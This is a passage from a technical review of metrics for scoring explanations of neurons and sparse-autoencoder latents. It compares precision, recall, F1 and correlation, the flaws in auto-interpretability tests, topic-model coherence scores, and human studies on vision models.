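Let TP be the number of inputs that have the label and activate the latent, FP the number that have the label but don't activate it, and FN the number that activate it without having the label. Then

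recall = TP / (TP + FN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Recall is the share of the latent's active inputs that the explanation covers. Precision is the share of covered inputs on which the latent really fires. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is high only if both are. (Some papers swap the names because they treat the latent as a detector of the concept. The sensitivity that Tian and colleagues measured is close to precision as defined here.)

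Suppose a concept appears in 100 of 10,000 inputs, and a latent fires on exactly those 100. The correct explanation of the latent scores 1 on every metric in the table below.

| Metric | 50 labels missing | 100 wrong labels added |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.995 | 0.990 |
| Recall | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.995 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.70 |

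Accuracy hardly moves because the latent is inactive on 9,900 inputs and both damaged explanations label nearly all of them correctly. Recall doesn't count inputs wrongly labeled as active, and precision doesn't count active inputs that the explanation misses. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on active inputs and the accuracy on inactive ones, and it hardly falls when the explanation is too broad.

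### Eighteen metrics on real neurons

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 metrics in eight settings. Four used neurons in the final or a hidden layer of image classifiers trained on ImageNet or Places365, a scene dataset. Two used detectors of bird attributes, such as wing colour, on the CUB200 dataset. The last two used the output neurons of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL for the 500 most common tokens. No setting used SAE latents. The team also simulated neurons that match a concept exactly, for concepts that appear in anywhere from half the inputs to one in 10,000.

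They rescaled each metric from 0 to 1 and counted the neurons whose score fell by more than 0.001. A metric passed if its score fell for over 90% of neurons on both tests, both on average across the eight settings and across the simulated neurons. The table gives the averages for the real neurons.

| Metric | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | Pass |
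| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | Pass |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | Pass |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | Pass |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | 94% | 100% | Pass |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | Fail |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | Fail |
| AUC | 95% | 59% | Fail |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 88% | 60% | Fail |
| Spearman correlation, top-and-random | 80% | 60% | Fail |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | Fail |
| Inverse AUC | 53% | 100% | Fail |
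| Mean activation difference | 60% | 99% | Fail |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | 64% | 100% | Fail |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | Fail |
| Spearman correlation | 64% | 49% | Fail |
| Weighted pointwise mutual information | 96% | 59% | Inconclusive |
| Inverse AUPRC | 99% | 96% | Inconclusive |

AUC is the same measure as the AUROC that Heap and colleagues reported for random models. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. The "inverse" versions predict the concept from the neuron instead of the neuron from the concept. Top-and-random means half the test inputs come from the neuron's strongest activations and half are random.

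Most of the failures come from rare concepts. For an ideal neuron whose concept appears in a fraction f of inputs, missing labels lower accuracy by f/2 and extra labels lower it by f. Extra labels lower balanced accuracy by f/(2(1 − f)). F1 falls by a third in both tests, however rare the concept is. In the worked example, f is 0.01, so accuracy falls by 0.005 with missing labels and 0.01 with extra labels, which is enough to count as a fall. When the concept appears in one input in 1,000, accuracy no longer reliably falls by more than 0.001.

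A failing metric may therefore still move in the right direction, but by too little to be useful. On the ImageNet transformer, adding wrong labels lowered balanced accuracy by more than 0.001 for only 23% of neurons, but by more than 0.0001 for 99.8%.

F1 and IoU passed on average, but in the final layer of the Places365 network they fell for only 57% of neurons when half the labels were missing. This may be because both metrics need a cut-off above which a neuron counts as active. If 100 inputs show the concept but the cut-off counts only the five strongest activations, F1 is 10/105, or 0.095. With half the labels gone, F1 is typically about 5/55, or 0.091, and it can rise if three of the five active inputs keep their labels. A metric that passes in general can thus fail with a badly chosen cut-off. Correlation needs no cut-off, and it fell for 99% of neurons in the same layer.

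Real mistakes are rarely random, so the team repeated the tests on ImageNet with real subclasses and superclasses of each concept. The same metrics passed. Some of the others did better than with random labels but still failed. Balanced accuracy, for example, fell for 65% of neurons with real superclasses and for none with random labels.

### Tests with equal numbers of active and random texts

Many auto-interpretability tests, in which a language model predicts a latent's activity from an explanation, use equal numbers of activating and random texts, so accuracy on them equals balanced accuracy. The over-broad explanation in the worked example is right about every activating text and wrongly predicts activity on 100 of the 9,900 inactive inputs, or about 1% of random texts. It therefore scores about 99.5%, even though half of the inputs it covers are inactive. The explanation with half its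 labels missing would score 75%, so the test penalises narrow explanations far more than broad ones.

Switching to F1 doesn't solve this if the test set stays balanced. The sample contains about one false alarm for every 99 correct predictions of activity, while the full data contain one for every correct prediction, so F1 is about 0.995 on the sample and 0.67 on the full data. Paulo and colleagues write that detection scoring measures both precision and recall because it includes inactive texts. It does measure precision within the test sample, but this can be very different from precision on ordinary text.

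The problem is worse for real latents because they activate in less than 0.01% of the relevant contexts, by Paulo and colleagues' estimate. At a rate of 0.01%, an explanation could match a hundred times as many texts as activate the latent and still score 99.5% on a balanced test.

Small samples add to the difficulty. With ten random passages, as in SAEBench, the over-broad explanation in the example has a 90% chance of producing no errors. Researchers could correct for the sampling by giving each random text more weight, as Oikarinen and colleagues suggest, but the estimate would be very noisy. The true precision in the example is 0.5. With 50 random texts, there is a 60% chance of no false alarms, which gives an estimate of 1, while a single false alarm gives an estimate of 0.34.

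Over-broad explanations seem to be common in practice. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an informal check in which language models turned some latents' descriptions into search patterns. Roughly half of the descriptions matched their latents almost perfectly (F1 of at least 99.5%), while the rest had high recall but lower precision, to varying degrees. The paper suggests testing explanations on harder negative examples, which are texts that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the latent. For the "stop" explanation that OpenAI's method scored too highly, these would be texts that use "stop" in phrases other than "don't stop" and "can't stop".

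Evaluation also requires harder examples because even F1 on a complete dataset can miss a mistake. If a latent fires on "Tom" only after "Hello", and "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the data, the explanation "Tom" gets a perfect score.

The extra-labels test also counts against two other common scores. Van der Ben and colleagues found detection to be the most stable of their four metrics, but they scored it by AUC on top-activating and random texts, so its stability does not show that it penalizes over-broad explanations. OpenAI's simulation score is a correlation on top-activating and random samples. This correlation fails the test, although it passes when inputs are sampled uniformly. Oikarinen and colleagues think this failure explains why *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found low F1 scores for explanations that OpenAI's method had rated very highly.

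A major reason researchers keep using weaker tests is that they require less labeling. Recall requires labels only for the inputs that activate a neuron strongly, while most of the metrics that pass the checks require labels for all inputs or a carefully corrected sample. One way to reduce the labeling is to measure recall on real texts and precision on texts generated to match the explanation, then combine the two into F1.

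### Neurons with known concepts

Oikarinen and colleagues ran a second evaluation on neurons whose meaning is known, mostly final-layer neurons that each stand for one class or token. They scored every pairing of a neuron with a candidate explanation and checked whether the correct pairs scored highest. Their summary figure is 1 if every correct pair outscores every incorrect one, and close to 0 for guessing.

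The five metrics that passed the label tests had the highest average scores across ten settings: correlation (0.88), cosine similarity (0.87), AUPRC (0.84), and F1 and IoU (both 0.81). But precision, which had failed, was close behind at 0.80. Recall averaged 0.67.

Two of the ImageNet settings show more clearly why the choice of wrong explanations matters. One used the 1,000 ordinary classes as candidates, while the other added 400 broader classes and neurons to represent them.

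| Metric | Ordinary classes only | With broader classes |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| F1 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.08 |

Even recall looked perfect when all the wrong explanations were unrelated to the right one. It did far worse when the candidates included broader classes, which cover everything the correct class covers.

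Cosine similarity passed both label tests and came second in this evaluation, but it has a serious flaw in that adding a constant to a neuron's activations can change its score. When the team added 1 to every activation of the bird-attribute neurons, which doesn't change what they respond to, the cosine similarity result dropped from 0.90 to 0.04. The other metrics' results did not change. The team therefore prefers correlation, which equals cosine similarity after subtracting the averages. A follow-up, *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), uses correlation across all inputs because it is principled and passes the label tests.

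### Replacing or ignoring the explanation

Oikarinen and colleagues changed the labels themselves, so their tests don't cover the language model that usually turns an explanation into predictions. Chen (2026) tested this step in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* with more drastic damage, giving the scorer another latent's explanation or ignoring the explanation entirely.

Chen examined stored fuzzing runs for 500 GPT-2 latents on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing latents. In fuzzing, the scorer judges whether marked tokens fit the explanation. The site had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the code. Neuronpedia had cut most activating examples so that the strongest activation fell on the middle token. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models that read the explanations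 averaged 0.838. When the marks on inactive examples were placed at random, the rule's expected score was 0.880.

The language models may not have used this shortcut, since their answers rarely matched the rule's in the few examples where the rule was wrong. But if a rule can match a score without the explanation, that score is weak evidence that the explanation is good.

Chen then built passages without the shortcut for 49 latents and used simulation scoring. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, scored 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 and 0.019, so both models used the explanations. Shuffling is a worthwhile control, but another latent's explanation is usually wrong about nearly everything, which makes it much easier to reject than one that is slightly too broad. A scorer could pass this control and still give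 "animal" and "pet" almost the same score.

### Correct explanations of the wrong things

All of these tests check whether a score falls when an explanation gets worse, not whether the latent reflects anything the model has learned to compute. For example, Heap and colleagues found a latent for ampersands in a randomised model. The explanation "fires on ampersands" could have an F1 of 1, and the score would fall if someone removed half the labels or added wrong ones, so the metric would be working correctly even though the model had learned nothing.

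Testing a claim about computation requires an intervention. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tests separately whether a neuron activates on all and only the texts that refer to a concept and whether it plays a causal role in how the model uses that concept. Oikarinen and colleagues cover only explanations of when a neuron activates. They consider explanations of a neuron's effect on the output equally important, and say that leaving them out may be the most significant limitation of their framework.

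## Comparing automatic scores with human judgement

SAE latents are meant for people to read, so a metric of describability should agree with how well people understand them. Topic-model researchers began testing a similar assumption in 2009. A topic model summarises a collection of documents as a set of topics. Each topic assigns a probability to every word, and each document is a mixture of topics. No list of correct topics exists, so researchers mostly compared models by held-out likelihood, the probability a model assigns to documents outside its training data.

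### Better predictions, less coherent topics

In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) tested whether topic models with higher likelihood produce topics that make more sense to people. In their word-intrusion task, a person sees six words in random order. Five are the topic's most probable words, and the sixth, the intruder, is improbable in this topic but probable in another. Most people quickly pick "apple" from "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow". If the other five words have nothing in common, people have to guess, and about one in six will be right. The score, called model precision, is the share of people who pick the intruder.

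A second task, topic intrusion, tests how the model assigns topics to documents. A person reads a document's title and first few sentences, then sees four topics, each represented by eight words. Three of them have the highest weights in the model's mixture for that document, and the fourth has a low weight. The person picks the topic that doesn't belong. The score is the average over people of

ln(weight of the real intruder) − ln(weight of the chosen topic)

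Zero is the best possible score. If the real intruder has a weight of 0.01 and someone picks a topic with a weight of 0.30, that answer contributes ln(0.01/0.30), or about −3.4.

The team trained three kinds of topic model (LDA, CTM and pLSI) with 50, 100 and 150 topics on 8,447 articles from the New York Times and 10,000 from Wikipedia. Eight online workers did each task. The table gives the average log likelihood per word on Wikipedia, where values closer to zero are better.

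| Topics | LDA | CTM | pLSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −7.526 | −7.533 | −7.538 |
| 100 | −7.463 | −7.439 | −7.475 |
| 150 | −7.427 | −7.387 | −7.436 |

Likelihood rose with the number of topics for every model on both collections. For CTM on Wikipedia, going from 50 to 150 topics made a held-out word about 16% more probable on average. CTM generally predicted held-out words best but did worst on word intrusion, where LDA usually did best. Average precision on word intrusion ranged from roughly 0.65 to 0.80 and tended to fall as likelihood rose, though the paper shows this only as a trend line and gives no correlation. On topic intrusion, the number of topics made little difference for LDA and pLSI, but CTM's scores fell as its likelihood rose.

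Held-out likelihood corresponds roughly to an SAE's evaluation loss, except that higher likelihood is better, and the number of topics corresponds to dictionary size. A researcher who required word intrusion scores to improve with likelihood would have rejected the word intrusion test, even though it directly measures what people can do.

The result has some weaknesses. CTM allows some topics to occur together more often than others, and Chang and colleagues point out that an intruder may come from a closely related topic, which would make the task harder even if the topic were clear. The trend also mixes differences between kinds of model with differences in size, whereas Anthropic's "strong prior" about loss concerned changes within one SAE design.

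*An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation* (Bhatia, Lau and Baldwin, 2017) reports a separate flaw in the topic-intrusion score, found by testing a model that gives nearly equal weight to all topics. If each of 50 topics has a weight of 0.02 in every document, the score is ln(0.02/0.02) = 0, which is perfect, whatever people choose. Because a useless model can get a perfect score, even a metric built on human answers needs a null-model test.

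SAEs also differ from topic models in ways that weaken the analogy. Evaluation loss includes a sparsity penalty, which researchers added partly to make latents easier to read, and likelihood has no such term. A topic is just a set of word probabilities, so its top words reveal much of it, while a latent can respond to the same word in one context and not in another. More importantly, people can read the documents that a topic model describes, but they can't directly read the model activations that an SAE describes. The topic-model results are a good reason not to assume that loss and size track human understanding, but they don't predict how SAEs will behave.

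### A coherence score that stopped matching people

Word intrusion is expensive, so developers of topic models turned to automatic measures of coherence. The most common is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which measures how much more often two words appear near each other than chance would predict:

NPMI = ln[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] / −ln P(a, b)

Suppose two words each appear in 1% of ten-word stretches of text, and both appear in 0.1%. If they occurred independently, both would appear in only 0.01%, so their normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI) is ln 10 / ln 1000, or about 0.33. A topic's score combines the NPMI values for all pairs of its top words. Early studies found that NPMI correlated with human judgements, and developers then largely stopped asking people to evaluate topics. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*,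 reviewed 40 papers on newer neural topic models and found no systematic human evaluation in any of them.

They then compared LDA with two neural models, D-VAE and ETM, on Wikipedia and New York Times articles. At least 15 people judged each topic on each of two tasks, word intrusion and a three-point rating of how well its words go together. They calculated that the eight workers in the 2009 study were too few to detect differences between models reliably.

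D-VAE clearly scored highest on NPMI. On Wikipedia, for example, its topics averaged 0.256, while LDA's averaged 0.156. Human judgements differed much less between models, and the two human tasks put different models first. Average accuracy on word intrusion was between 0.7 and 0.8 for all three models, and D-VAE's was the highest. Average ratings were between 2.5 and 2.8, and LDA's was the highest.

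Across topics, the rank correlations between automatic and human scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.48, depending on the task, the metric and the text used to count words. Human raters agreed much more with one another, with one rater's scores correlating at 0.75 on average with the mean of the others'. Disagreement among raters therefore cannot explain most of why automatic scores matched theirs less well.

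To see how this affects the choice of model, Hoyle and colleagues repeatedly drew two random sets of 50 topics and treated them as the output of two models. Between 31% and 48% of the differences that were significant by NPMI were absent from the human scores. The lowest such rate for any metric and setting was 19%.

This was partly because the metrics gave higher scores to obscure topics. A list of stock-market abbreviations such as "6mo", "otc" and "qtr" had an NPMI of 0.56 but a human rating of only 1.6. A topic with "medicaid", "hospitals" and "uninsured" had an NPMI of 0.13 and a rating of 2.8. People knew most of the words in a topic over 90% of the time for LDA, but only 70% of the time for D-VAE. Leaving out people who didn't know the words raised D-VAE's human scores, but the metrics still exaggerated the differences between models.

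NPMI was better validated than most SAE metrics because researchers had compared its scores with human judgements. But that comparison covered older models. The neural models produced different kinds of topics, with higher NPMI values than those in the original validation, so the validation might not have applied to them. Anthropic took a similar risk in its comparison of six SAE designs.

The human tests have gaps too. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely, if ever, run word intrusion on specialised collections. It adds a task in which people recognise sets of words that mix topics. This task measures whether topics are distinct from one another, which word intrusion mostly doesn't measure, much as scores for single latents don't measure feature splitting.

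### People and language models on the same latents

Human ratings can validate an automatic score only if people rate the same latents as the automatic method. Human ratings are sometimes collected for other purposes, as when Anthropic's team blindly rated 100 latents in June 2024 to compare SAE designs.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) uses an intruder test modelled on the one for topics. The rater sees five passages of 32 tokens, four of which activate the latent, and has to find the one that doesn't (the intruder). The four activating passages all come from one randomly chosen tenth of the latent's range of activations, so the test covers weak activations as well as strong ones. Marks show which tokens activate the latent, except in the intruder, where they are on random tokens. A rater who guesses is right 20% of the time.

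Like Anthropic's sort eval, the test needs no written explanation, so it avoids errors by an explainer and allows for latents that people can recognise but not easily describe.

Paulo and Belrose served as the human raters, judging 56 latents from four SAEs for a small language model, with about 10 to 20 sets of passages per latent. Their accuracy averaged 65% overall and 78% for the strongest tenth of activations. It was above 80% for a third of the latents and below 30% for about one in seven. The next table shows how well automatic scores for the same latents correlated with human accuracy.

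| Automatic score | Correlation with human accuracy |
|---|---|
| Intruder test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.84 |
| Intruder test, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 |
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Detection | 0.50 |
| Example embedding | 0.48 |

(Example embedding uses a small model to measure whether the passages that activate a latent resemble one another.)

Claude was thus a good, if slightly stricter, substitute for a person on the intruder test. People usually scored higher than the language models, so Claude is unlikely to have relied on patterns too subtle for people to notice.

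Agreement was weaker for the two scores that depend on explanations, which researchers also report more often. Detection scores, with a correlation of 0.50, account for about a quarter of the variance in human accuracy, while fuzzing scores account for nearly half. With 56 latents, the 95% confidence intervals for the correlations are wide, at roughly 0.27 to 0.67 for detection, 0.52 to 0.81 for fuzzing and 0.74 to 0.90 for Claude's intruder test. Human accuracy is noisy with so few sets per latent, but this affects every row of the table, so it cannot explain why detection agreed with human accuracy so much less than Claude's intruder test did.

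Claude's scores correlate better with the human ratings partly because Claude does the same task as the human raters. If some latents are easy for reasons specific to that task, such as an intruder with oddly placed marks, the correlation could be higher because of what Campbell and Fiske call method variance. The correlations for fuzzing and detection are lower, but they are arguably more informative about whether automatic and human methods measure the same thing, because the tasks differ. However, if the explainer describes a clear latent badly, the latent's fuzzing and detection scores would fall without any effect on the intruder test.

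The two raters agreed well (0.87) on 40 latents with three to five sets each. Claude's scores correlated at 0.86 with one rater's but only 0.69 with the other's. Both raters knew the purpose of the study and had long experience with SAEs, so the results may not hold for other readers.

A researcher who wants to compare SAEs also needs their average automatic scores to agree with human judgement, and Paulo and Belrose report agreement only across individual latents. A metric could separate clear latents from muddled ones and still rank two SAEs wrongly, for example if it were biased towards one design. Paulo and Belrose also tested only finished SAEs, so their results do not show whether human accuracy rises as an SAE trains.

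### Larger human studies on vision models

The largest of these human studies looked at the original units of image classifiers instead of SAE latents. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested 767 units from nine models. For each unit, a participant saw nine images that strongly activate it and nine that activate it least, then chose which of two new images activates it more. About 30 people judged each unit, and more than 1,900 took part in total.

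People answered correctly about 80% of the time for every model. Neither model size (6.8 million to 89 million parameters) nor the amount of training data (about a million or 400 million images) made a practical difference. Two of the more recent designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, the oldest model tested.

The answers then served as a standard for an automatic score. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participant with a program that measures how similar images look. For each new image, the program calculates how much more it resembles the strongly activating examples than the weakly activating ones. If Δ₁ is this difference for the correct image and Δ₂ is the difference for the other one, the estimated chance of a correct choice is

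p = σ(α(Δ₁ − Δ₂))

where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and α is a constant that the team fitted to the human results for 5% of the units. The machine interpretability score (MIS) is the average of p over 20 such choices.

Across units, the correlation between MIS and human accuracy was 0.80. The highest possible was about 0.82, because 30 answers per unit give a rough estimate of human accuracy. For averages over whole models, the correlation was 0.98. There were 14 of these averages, because two of the nine models appeared in several settings. Those settings probably include harder versions of the task, so some of the agreement may come from differences in task difficulty rather than between models.

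The team also tested the score on units that nobody had rated. They picked the 42 units with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest in each of two models, then recruited 236 people to do the task. People did best on the units with high scores and worst on those with low scores, with a correlation of 0.85. This is much better evidence than a rising training curve, because the team made its predictions before collecting the answers. A metric that only followed training or size could not have predicted which units in a single finished model people would understand.

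### How the score changed as a vision model trained

Because MIS is automatic, the team could track it in a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, over 100 passes through the training images. The score was already above chance before training and rose to about 0.93 during the first pass. It then declined for the rest of training, while classification accuracy improved. Across 835 trained models, more accurate classifiers also tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of −0.5 to −0.6.

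In this experiment the model itself was changing, whereas the training checks on SAE metrics follow the SAE while the model under study stays fixed. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel suggest that the model first learned simple detectors, such as ones for blue, and later replaced them with more complex ones that are harder to recognise. If so, MIS fell because the units became harder for people to understand. A researcher who required an interpretability metric to rise as the model trained would then have rejected one that closely matches human judgement.

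However, the curve consists of automatic scores, and the human validation used only fully trained models. The explanation is plausible and fits the team's example images, but human answers for units at several stages of training would be better evidence.

In a small side experiment, Zimmermann and colleagues also used MIS to compare a vision model's original units with the latents of two kinds of SAE, and found no systematic difference. This is surprising because latents did much better than neurons in Bricken and colleagues' blind ratings. However, Zimmermann's team had not checked MIS against human answers for SAE latents.

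### Problems with the human standard

Human scores depend on the task, and in the two-choice task with images, people can beat chance without informative examples of what strongly activates a unit. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's activation range, which carry almost no information about what activates it. People should then have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 (62 participants) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32 (46 participants). They could probably rule out the image that resembled the weakly activating examples.

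In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. But ViT-B/32 was about 26 points above its new baseline, while ResNet-50 was about 23 points above its own. Subtracting the baseline is a rough correction, since knowing what a unit does not respond to is also part of understanding it. Still, a three-point difference is not enough to tell which model is easier to interpret. MIS also compares images with the weakly activating examples, so some of its agreement with people may come from the same loophole.

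Raters also judge a unit by the examples that researchers select. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated their test on two models, using new images from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the images that activate it most. Accuracy fell sharply, even though the new images still activate the unit more strongly than 99% of other images do. Units that people understood well in the easier test were not necessarily understood well in the harder one. A metric that matches people's judgements of the strongest examples may therefore match an impression that is wrong for most of a unit's activity.

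People can also feel that they understand a latent when they don't. Colin and colleagues designed two further tasks, this time for SAE latents from six vision models. In one, participants clicked on the part of a new image where they expected the latent to be active. In the other, they wrote a short description and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The study used answers from 377 people. The table shows the results for the five models of similar size. A clicking score of 50 is chance level and 100 is the maximum. Agreement measures how similar people's descriptions of the same latent were.

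| Model | Clicking | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-B | 86 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

DINOv2 had the highest confidence and the lowest scores on both other measures. The differences in confidence are small, but they are a good reason not to validate a metric by asking people how clear a latent seems. The clicking and description tasks ranked the models similarly, with correlations of about 0.8 across all six. Because the tasks have so little in common, this agreement is decent evidence that they measure the same thing, although six models is a small sample.

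People also sometimes miss a real pattern. In the study by Hoyle and colleagues, one LDA topic contained "bedroom", "bath", "taxes" and "broker". It matched property listings in the New York Times, but only 23% of people found the intruder. A latent for a specialised concept could have the same problem, so the choice of raters matters. A chemist may easily recognise a latent that looks like noise to an online worker, and a language model that knows some chemistry may score it more accurately than the worker does.

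Agreement with people supports a metric only as a measure of describability, because even more raters or better tasks would not reveal what the model computes. Paulo and Belrose mention a test they tried in earlier work that does involve the model. Someone who understands a set of latents should be able to predict their activations and substitute the predictions for the true values while the language model runs, without making its output much worse. They describe the results as mostly negative. This test requires the right activation on every token, whereas a rater can pick the odd passage out of five with only a rough idea of when a latent is active.
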